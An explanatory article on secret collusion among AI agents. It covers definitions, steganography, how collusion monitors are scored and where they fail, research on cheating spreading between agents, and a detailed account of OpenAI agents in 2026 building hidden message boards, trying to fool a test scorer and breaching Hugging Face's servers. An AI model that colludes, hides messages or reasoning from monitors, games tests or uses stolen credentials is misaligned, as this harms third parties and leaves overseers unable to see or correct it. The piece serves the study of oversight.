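# Secret collusion among AI agents and the cost of monitoring for it

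## What secret collusion is

Secret collusion occurs when AI agents coordinate in ways that depart from the rules or aims of the people who deployed them, and conceal the true nature of that coordination from whoever checks their work. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) coined the term when the danger was still mostly theoretical. The danger is now less theoretical. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documented about 18,000 posts on the public internet by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to their tasks.

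*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collusion from two other ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, the agents do cooperate, but the people in charge do not want them to.

### Agents, overseers and monitors

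An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and often exchanging messages with other agents. Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system. Most agents in collusion research run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they coordinate in ordinary prose. They are often copies of one model with different instructions.

The overseer is the person or system responsible for checking how the agents behave, and a monitor is a tool the overseer uses to watch them and raise alarms. Motwani and colleagues combine the two into one "monitoring agent", which may be software, a human or a combination of both. The weakest version reads every message the agents exchange. A stronger version also inspects each agent's internal state, and an active one can insert its own messages.

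A company might ask five agents, A to E, to decide which of two applicants to hire. The agents read both applicants' files, talk for four rounds in a shared discussion that the overseer can read, and then vote. The files favour the first applicant, but B and D have privately agreed to get the second one hired. Two votes out of five are not enough, so they need to win over at least one other agent. B raises a doubt about the first applicant's references, and a few messages later D says the doubt is persuasive. A conscientious committee member could have written either message, but these are collusion because B and D wrote them to carry out their private agreement.

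B and D are the coalition, the subset of agents that collude. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated 2,500 committee discussions structured much like this one, with three to eight agents and subjects that included hiring.

### What counts as collusion

Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination between agents that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended, so the definition depends entirely on the designer's intentions. B and D are not colluding if they divide up the reading over a private channel the company gave them for that purpose, but they would be if they used it to settle on the weaker applicant.

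Motwani and colleagues stress that secret collusion requires no intent to deceive, since it can arise when training pushes agents towards a badly specified objective. Leaving intent out of the definition seems right, because intent is hard to establish even in people, and an applicant who loses a job because agents colluded is harmed whether or not the agents meant to deceive anyone.

Their wording on secrecy is narrower than later usage. They assume a monitor that can read every channel, so their agents have to use steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content. Mohsin and Rahman also apply the term "secret collusion" to agents that talk in a private channel the monitor cannot see. Using one term for both makes sense because in each case the overseer sees an ordinary discussion and is misled about what the agents are doing.

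The committee can go several ways, and only one of them is secret collusion:

| What happens in the committee | What it is |
|---|---|
| B and D divide the reading, as the company allows, and vote on the evidence | Permitted cooperation |
| B and D agree in the shared discussion to push the weaker applicant through | Open collusion |
| B and D agree on it out of the overseer's sight and argue as if independently | Secret collusion |
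| B and D exchange no messages, but each has learned that backing the other's favourite pays off | Tacit collusion |
| B misleads the other four on its own | Lone deception |

Mohsin and Rahman included several of these near misses in their simulations. When agents had a private channel and an honest reason to use it, all of them voted for the wrong option in 2% of episodes. When they had secret instructions to collude, the figure was 41%. It was 43% for agents that received the same instructions but believed they were acting alone, so anyone looking only at the votes would struggle to tell a conspiracy from a set of lone deceivers. The difference matters because removing B fixes a committee in which B is the only liar, but leaves D in place if D is lying too.

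Other researchers define collusion differently. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, under which agents collude when at least two of them gain and at least one other agent loses. Rose and colleagues object that "gain" is hard to define because nobody knows whether language models have coherent preferences, and that the injured party may be outside the group, as the rejected applicant is. Their own definition requires that the members of the coalition have communicated and that each of them then takes an action the operator regards as harmful. They would have liked to require that the communication caused the action, but testing this means rerunning the episode without the message, which an overseer usually cannot do.

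*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by the damage it does. A coalition colludes to degree Δ if its choices leave the group's result at least Δ below what the group achieves when it works as intended. If the first applicant is worth 10 to the company and the second is worth 7, a pact that gets the second hired instead of the first lowers the result by 3. This measure misses pacts that fail, because they do no damage, so Nakamura and colleagues keep a separate category for attempted collusion. Failed attempts, which an overseer would surely also want to know about, are not rare. In 588 of Mohsin and Rahman's 1,000 collusion episodes, at least one colluder did not vote for the target.

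### The prisoners' problem

The problem of hiding a message from a guard who reads it is much older than language models. In 1984, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described two accomplices about to be locked in widely separated cells. They can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's trustees. The warden suspects an escape plan, but he allows the messages on condition that he can read all of them, because he hopes to trick one prisoner with a forged or altered message. The prisoners accept because they can't plan an escape without messages. Since they expect forgeries, they insist that each message carry a check that lets the receiver confirm who wrote it.

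The sender hides the message in the authentication bits. Simmons later summarised the result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* for a message with *m* bits of readable text and *r* bits of authentication. The sender can use *l* of those *r* bits, where *l* is smaller than *r*, to carry something only the intended receiver will find. The readable text does not change, but protection against forgery falls to *r* − *l* bits. With *r* = 20, a blind forgery succeeds about once in a million tries. If 8 of the 20 bits carry the hidden message, it succeeds about once in 4,000. Simmons also showed that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the hidden channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography.

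The overseer is in the warden's position and, like him, has to let messages through. A committee of agents that cannot talk is useless, so the company must allow discussion that a coalition could exploit. The company is worse off than the warden in one respect, because he knows which two people want to escape. The overseer of a hiring committee does not know which agents are colluding, or whether any are, and most of the committees it watches may be honest.

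### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

For that reason, researchers judge a monitor on honest cases as well as collusive ones. A monitor typically gives each episode, here one committee's discussion, a suspicion score. The overseer sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores nine committees on a scale from 0 to 100. The five honest committees score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and the four that contain a coalition score 35, 60, 80 and 90.

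The false-alarm rate is the share of honest episodes that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of collusive episodes that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Honest committees flagged | False-alarm rate | Collusive committees flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

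AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random collusive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four collusive and five honest committees make 20 pairs. The collusive committee that scored 35 is above three honest ones, the one that scored 60 is above four, and the other two are above all five. The collusive committee therefore has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

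The detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.85, but an overseer who could tolerate no false alarms would miss half the coalitions. The gap between AUROC and the share of collusion caught can be much larger in real results. One detector that Mohsin and Rahman tested had an AUROC of 0.78 but caught only 6% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm because it includes how well the detector ranks cases at thresholds no overseer would use.

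Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many examples without collusion. With five honest committees, the lowest observable rate above zero is 20%. Mohsin and Rahman had 1,900 episodes without collusion, so a 1% rate meant 19 false alarms.

### Where collusion comes from

B and D could have formed their pact in several ways, the simplest being that somebody told them to. Most of the experiments work this way, because researchers can then produce collusion on demand and label every episode reliably. Mohsin and Rahman gave each colluder private instructions to steer the group without being noticed. Outside the laboratory, such instructions might come from an attacker who had hacked an agent or slipped text into its input.

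Agents can also come to collude through their training or circumstances, without being instructed to. Rose and colleagues point to work by Mathew and colleagues in which simple steganography emerged from badly specified training incentives. In a study of nineteen models, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents with no hidden goal a secret channel and reported that most models showed some tendency to collude. This result needs careful reading because the sample message they print for this condition is, by itself, good teamwork. In it, one agent claims a poster-copying task, suggests that its partner take another job and proposes to avoid duplicates.

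Rose and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in an experiment where two agents accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from sending enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. An AI judge found collusive reasoning in the agents' written justifications and reflections in only 2 of those 229 rounds. The researchers say they cannot yet tell whether the rest were deliberate collusion or just poor judgement.

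Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. Calvano and colleagues, whose work Motwani and colleagues describe, showed that pricing programs that learn by trial and error can learn to collude with no explicit channel between them. Whether this counts as secret collusion is partly a matter of definition. Rose and colleagues say that collusion requires communication, and that without it agents are merely coordinating. But they count watching another agent's past actions as communication, and pricing programs do this when they respond to each other's prices, so the distinction doesn't clearly exclude them.

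The source matters because a monitor trained on examples may learn a difference between the collusive and honest ones other than the collusion itself. In a typical experiment, every colluder but no honest agent has a secret instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. They trained an activation probe, a small classifier that works on a model's internal numerical states, to distinguish colluders from refusers, and it achieved an AUROC of 1.00. When they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the AUROC fell to 0.61. They acknowledge that unfamiliar input may explain some of the drop, but much of the probe's apparent success at detecting collusion came from detecting the instruction.

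The same probe scored 0.50, no better than chance, on episodes where collusion had arisen without instruction. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 on those episodes, because the agents discussed their collusion openly in the channel. Five detection methods trained on instructed collusion scored between 0.49 and 0.73 on the rounds that Rose and colleagues studied, where the agents almost never put their reasoning about collusion into words. Two collections of uninstructed collusion can therefore require different monitors, and a monitor's success on one is weak evidence that it will work on the other.

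Tacit collusion differs even more. A monitor that searches messages for an agreement can't detect it, however well the monitor performs on B and D, because the agents never made an agreement. Likewise, an overseer who sees pricing programs drift towards high prices learns very little about whether a hiring committee would make a deal and hide it.

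## Why agents would collude

Agents have a reason to collude in secret when colluding helps them with their task and they pay only for collusion that the overseer sees. Motwani and colleagues express this in a small model where each agent's objective, *J*, is the sum of two parts:

*J* = *g* + *h*

The task part, *g*, is the agent's main goal, such as raising the value of an investment portfolio. The rule-keeping part, *h*, covers the limits on how the agent may pursue that goal, such as not committing fraud. Motwani and colleagues assume that open and secret collusion raise *g* equally, but that only open collusion lowers *h*.

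Suppose honest work earns an agent 10, collusion raises that to 14, and the overseer deducts 8 for any collusion it sees:

| Behaviour | Task part *g* | Rule-keeping part *h* | Total *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Open collusion | 14 | −8 | 6 |
| Secret collusion | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Secret collusion earns the most, and a heavier penalty would not change that. If the overseer deducted 80 instead of 8, open collusion would fall to −66 and secret collusion would still earn 14.

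Motwani and colleagues derive the whole ranking (secret collusion, then honest work, then open collusion) from their two assumptions, but those assumptions guarantee only that secret collusion comes first. With a penalty of 3, for example, open collusion would earn 11 and beat honest work.

### What the model assumes

Whether collusion raises *g* depends on how the company scores its agents. In the hiring committee, B and D gain nothing from their pact if the company rewards every agent for the quality of the person hired. But if it scores each agent by how often the committee adopts that agent's recommendation, B and D can both score higher by trading votes.

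The model also assumes that agents can hide collusion without losing task performance or being caught. If disguising their messages lowered the agents' task performance by 5 points, secret collusion would earn them 9, less than honest work. Honest work would also earn them more if the overseer caught and penalised more than half of the secret collusion, though that much checking may be expensive.

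The model also compares only the case where all the agents behave one way with the case where they all behave another. It leaves out whether B could do even better by breaking its pact with D, and how B and D found each other.

Agents can learn to collude without intending to deceive. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the score cannot include a penalty for something the overseer never noticed. Motwani and colleagues add that communication can make a task easier, so training may favour it simply because it helps.

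Evidence for this comes from models trained individually. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies training in which the score rewards both the behaviour the designers want and cheating, only some of which can be detected. When the experimenters penalised the detectable cheating, the models ended up with a high rate of undetectable cheating. The experimenters chose settings where penalties fail, so the result shows that this can happen but gives very little indication of how often it does.

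*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a similar result by Baker and colleagues. Their monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. After they made the monitor's verdict part of the training score, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. In both cases, the penalty applied to what the overseer could see, and training led the agents to hide the behaviour. Neither experiment involved a coalition, whose members would also have to stay coordinated.

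### Do trained agents pursue reward?

In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers a similar but broader explanation. Models first learn to imitate human writing. Developers then train them by trial and error to reason, carry out tasks with tools, and behave in ways human raters approve of. Bengio argues that the resulting system behaves as if it were still pursuing whatever training rewarded, so the way to predict its behavior is to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do.

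Bengio argues that it is rational for agents with overlapping goals to communicate so they can coordinate. Imitating human text may also lead agents to do this, since the people who wrote the training text were pursuing their own goals. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. He says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.

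OpenAI's account of its own models is at least compatible with this. In July 2026, its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had inadvertently trained them to cheat and to communicate with each other, according to Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Long before Bengio's essay, people disputed whether rewarding something in training makes an agent pursue it. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022, argues that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, but need not produce an agent that aims at reward. The essay's test is which one an agent chooses when it can have either the reward or the thing that was rewarded, but not both. If developers rewarded an agent for eating pizza, a true reward optimiser would reliably take the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

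A passage in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* concedes that OpenAI's o3 model would probably not seize control of its own reward signal, and that it pursues "the task" only in certain kinds of coding work. But the passage argues that o3's version of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. If that tendency grows, it argues, reinforcement learning will become unsafe for much the same reasons as it would with a true reward optimiser.

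*Physics of RL* suggests that training on more varied tasks may make agents more likely to reason about reward instead of relying on fixed habits. That is plausible, because a fixed habit can be enough for one kind of task, while working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. But the result comes from a simplified mathematical model, and real training may well behave differently.

The disagreement matters most for predicting collusion in situations that training never covered. If training has only given agents a habit of sharing answers on coding tests, they may never collude on a hiring committee. Agents that work out what earns reward could collude wherever doing so earns it. Collusion is a concern under either view, because both predict it in settings close to those where training rewarded it.

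Some cooperation among agents is hard to explain by individual reward. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that agents used various tactics to keep other AI agents from being deleted, although nobody had told them to.

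Agents may collude because they imitate human loyalty or because their training rewarded whole teams. These explanations seem at least as good as extending the *g* + *h* model by adding other agents' success to *g*. If *g* can include any goal, the model can be made to fit any behaviour after the fact, so it predicts very little.

### Collusion without messages

The clearest examples of tacit collusion come from pricing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two competing sellers. A simple learning program set each seller's price. In every round, it received the previous prices, picked one of 15 possible prices, and updated its estimate of the long-run profit from that choice.

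The programs learned to charge above the competitive price. They typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing sellers. When the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price.

Retaliation keeps the high price stable. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 in that round. If the rival retaliates with two rounds of low prices, undercutting earns 15 + 6 + 6 = 27 over three rounds, while keeping the high price earns 30. If the rival retaliates for only one round, undercutting earns 21 over two rounds, compared with 20 for keeping the high price, so the high price does not last.

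*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that help collusion survive among people and firms. Collusion is easier when a small group interacts repeatedly, its members can see what the others do, newcomers find it hard to enter, the group can punish members who stop cooperating, and outside monitoring is weak. The simulated sellers met most of these conditions by design, and their collusion weakened as the group grew. The share of the extra profit they captured fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

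These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so it was reasonable to doubt that the same would happen in a real market. Language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing sellers over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and profits and keep notes. They were instructed to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level.

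Small changes in the wording of those instructions shifted prices substantially. The agents' wariness of price wars also helped keep prices high. A company could therefore cause collusion with an instruction that looks harmless, and an overseer reading the agents' notes would see what any cautious manager might write.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated financial traders that had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error how aggressively to use it. Competing traders would normally trade hard on such information and push the price towards the asset's true value. The simulated traders learned to hold back without any agreement or communication, and they earned more than they would have under competition. The paper found two separate ways in which traders reached this outcome.

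When random trading by others was light, the traders behaved much like the pricing programs, with a suspicious price movement triggering a spell of aggressive trading. When random trading was heavy, there was no such threat. The traders had tried aggressive strategies, lost money through bad luck, and abandoned them too early. Because they all learned in the same way, they all made this mistake, which happened to be profitable for the group.

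The *g* + *h* model doesn't fit this second route well, because nobody chose to collude and no trader was holding back for fear of retaliation.

### How cheating spreads between teammates

Agents can also pick up rule-breaking from one another's work. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and always failed correct code. They were instructed not to write code merely to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it found a forbidden way to pass the faulty test instead of failing it or reporting it.

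When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record but not that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated.

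Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

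Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Real incidents rarely show whether agents misbehaved because other agents influenced them or because they were already inclined to. Bad behaviour appears to have spread through OpenAI's agents in 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents that found the message board were probably already exploring ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher planted the cheats and decided which agents saw one.

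Agents copied a cheat far more often when the record labelled it accepted, but most still copied one labelled rejected. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, since under some instructions many agents cheated even with an empty record.

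Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and many agents cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. It also provides a method, because it includes working code for a test that no honest solution can pass. In the *g* + *h* model, agents learn from the label what *h* punishes in practice, and from the code how to raise *g*. If permission were the only cause, seeing a cheater penalised should have stopped most of the copying, so the method probably matters a good deal.

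Cheating carried over to new work only under some conditions. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

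Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had approved the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. This may help explain why a cheat spread through a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs at Google DeepMind. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents cleared the last 34 problems in 27 minutes by sharing the cheat. About 24% of the agents audited fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to enforce the rules.

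Vaid's agents made no agreement and hid nothing from the researcher, so they were not secretly colluding. But when 94% of a group's members break the same rule, they can do as much damage as a conspiracy, and an overseer looking for a conspiracy would not find one.

### Why copies make easy partners

A coalition needs members that are willing to cooperate and able to understand each other. Copies of the same model are more likely to meet both conditions. If training has reinforced cheating or unsanctioned messages in a model, every copy starts with the same tendency, so one copy has little need to persuade another to join.

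Copies of a model can understand each other more easily because they have so much knowledge in common. Motwani and colleagues distinguish the local knowledge in an agent's instructions and other input from the global knowledge stored in its network. B and D may have read different files, but if they are copies, their global knowledge is identical. This shared knowledge matters for hidden messages because the sender and receiver must settle on the same conventions before they can communicate. If they cannot discuss the conventions, they may still converge on an option that stands out to both, which game theorists call a focal point or Schelling point.

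Suppose B and D must each choose one of ten doubts to raise about the first applicant, and cannot consult each other. If they choose at random, they will match one time in ten. If both are copies of a model that picks the same favourite 70% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly, they will match half the time. Two honest copies would match just as often, so the overseer cannot treat agreement between copies as proof of a pact or as two independent opinions.

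There is little direct evidence that copies of one model collude more readily than different models do. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by a real agent but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. This is consistent with models finding code from their own kind more persuasive, although the two sets of cheats may have differed in other ways. Agents do not seem to be swayed by recognising their own work, because they copied a cheat slightly less often when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt than when it came from a teammate. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on a single model, and several other models also copied accepted cheats. A cleaner test would compare how often agents use the same cheat when shown it in teams of copies and in mixed teams.

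## The message boards OpenAI's agents built in 2026

In May 2026, two groups of OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for other agents in places where OpenAI had not meant them to write, one on public wikis and the other on a server inside OpenAI. Their first known attempts came a day apart, on 11 and 12 May, but collusion.wiki concludes that the groups were probably separate, and OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the later attack on Hugging Face. If the groups were separate, agents came up with the idea of a shared message board at least twice, which makes a common cause in their training or tasks more likely than one lucky discovery.

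### The public wikis

The agents on the wikis were answering timed questions, usually in sets of five, by searching the web. In one set, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and a break of more than 43 minutes, then about a minute each for later questions. An agent that could get those answers from another agent had a large advantage. OpenAI let the agents read the web for this task but tried to stop them from writing to it.

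On 24 May, the agents managed to post to DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Their first posts were lists of useful links. A moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up on 2 June, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison.

The agents returned in much greater numbers on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They now addressed each other directly, asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Some tried to predict which questions they would get next. When one agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

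The public learned of this only because outsiders were searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that a group including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the posts in late August and published its findings on 4 September. About half of the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs pointed to cloud computers that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

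Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names. The number of agents could be quite different, since nothing stopped an agent from using several names.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more sites. By 9 September, Reuters had counted at least 10, and *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported at least 12. Many volunteers searched for strings of data that also appeared on the German wiki. This method misses sites that deleted the posts or that agents used for something else, so the true number may well be higher.

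Outsiders could read the agents' posts on the wikis but not their chains of thought, so they know much more about what the agents shared than about why they shared it. Investigators had both the posts and the chains of thought for the board inside OpenAI.

### The board inside OpenAI

OpenAI ran a package server called Artifactory that let agents without internet access install software. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI erased this first board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the server after an outage. It restarted its cybersecurity tests a day later.

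The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

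*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

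According to a summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents took four hours to develop a method that produced the correct flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but most of the agents' work on the board over the next few days, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool one.

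### How the agents organised themselves

PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. This successor divided the research into projects, all aimed at making a cheat look like an honest solution, and assigned other agents to them. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received work from the successor often passed parts of that work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, and 9 of them had received an assignment that traced back to the successor.

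The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a piece of work, tell others to HOLD, or VETO a plan. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead after none replied in time.

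By 13 July, agents had begun to treat impersonation as a risk, after one of them mistakenly posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys that let others verify their messages, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures were meant to guard against forgeries by other agents, whereas Simmons's prisoners wanted protection against forgeries by the warden. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

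Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, agents could gather evidence about the scorer only while it was running, so one of them had to submit its work and end its run. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. They also looked for agents that had already seen a flag obtained by cheating. The agents called these "poisoned" and assumed the scorer would fail them anyway.

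One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its gut said not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. Another agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

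Agents sometimes described such choices as altruistic, but many of them gave up little by their own estimate. One poisoned agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed gathering evidence from the scorer later cancelled its own experiment because it judged the risk to its task too high. An agent that has already given up on its own task can help others while barely reducing *g*, the task part of the earlier model.

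That explains the sacrifices better than it explains everyday behaviour on the board. Most agents shared discoveries freely without any clear benefit to their own task, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that tried to free-ride on the others' work. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and the agents may have carried that habit over to the board.

### The attack on Hugging Face

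Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held data that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next day, it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 took part in all. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. Agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

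Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

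The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. Even so, the table suggests that most agents did not need an order to join, because they already shared a goal and the board showed them a way to pursue it.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread between teammates in much the same way.

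Agents on the board also occasionally restrained one another. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

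Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four causes: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

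The tasks that agents discussed on the board are evidence for the second cause. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them.

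Some tasks that no model had solved may still be possible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended weakness, which is more than the share of tasks that no model had solved. Either that estimate is too high or models had solved some of these tasks by another route. Either way, OpenAI was asking very persistent agents to do things that many of them could not do honestly, and it gave them no good way to stop.

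OpenAI traces the communication to training. It teaches its models to delegate work and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. It believes that some agents generalised from this and looked for other channels when they lacked the tool. Typically, one agent left itself a note on a shared system, and a second agent found it and realised that another agent was there. Training then rewarded some of the collaboration that followed.

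To see how this developed, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the agents' chains of thought from one of the training runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

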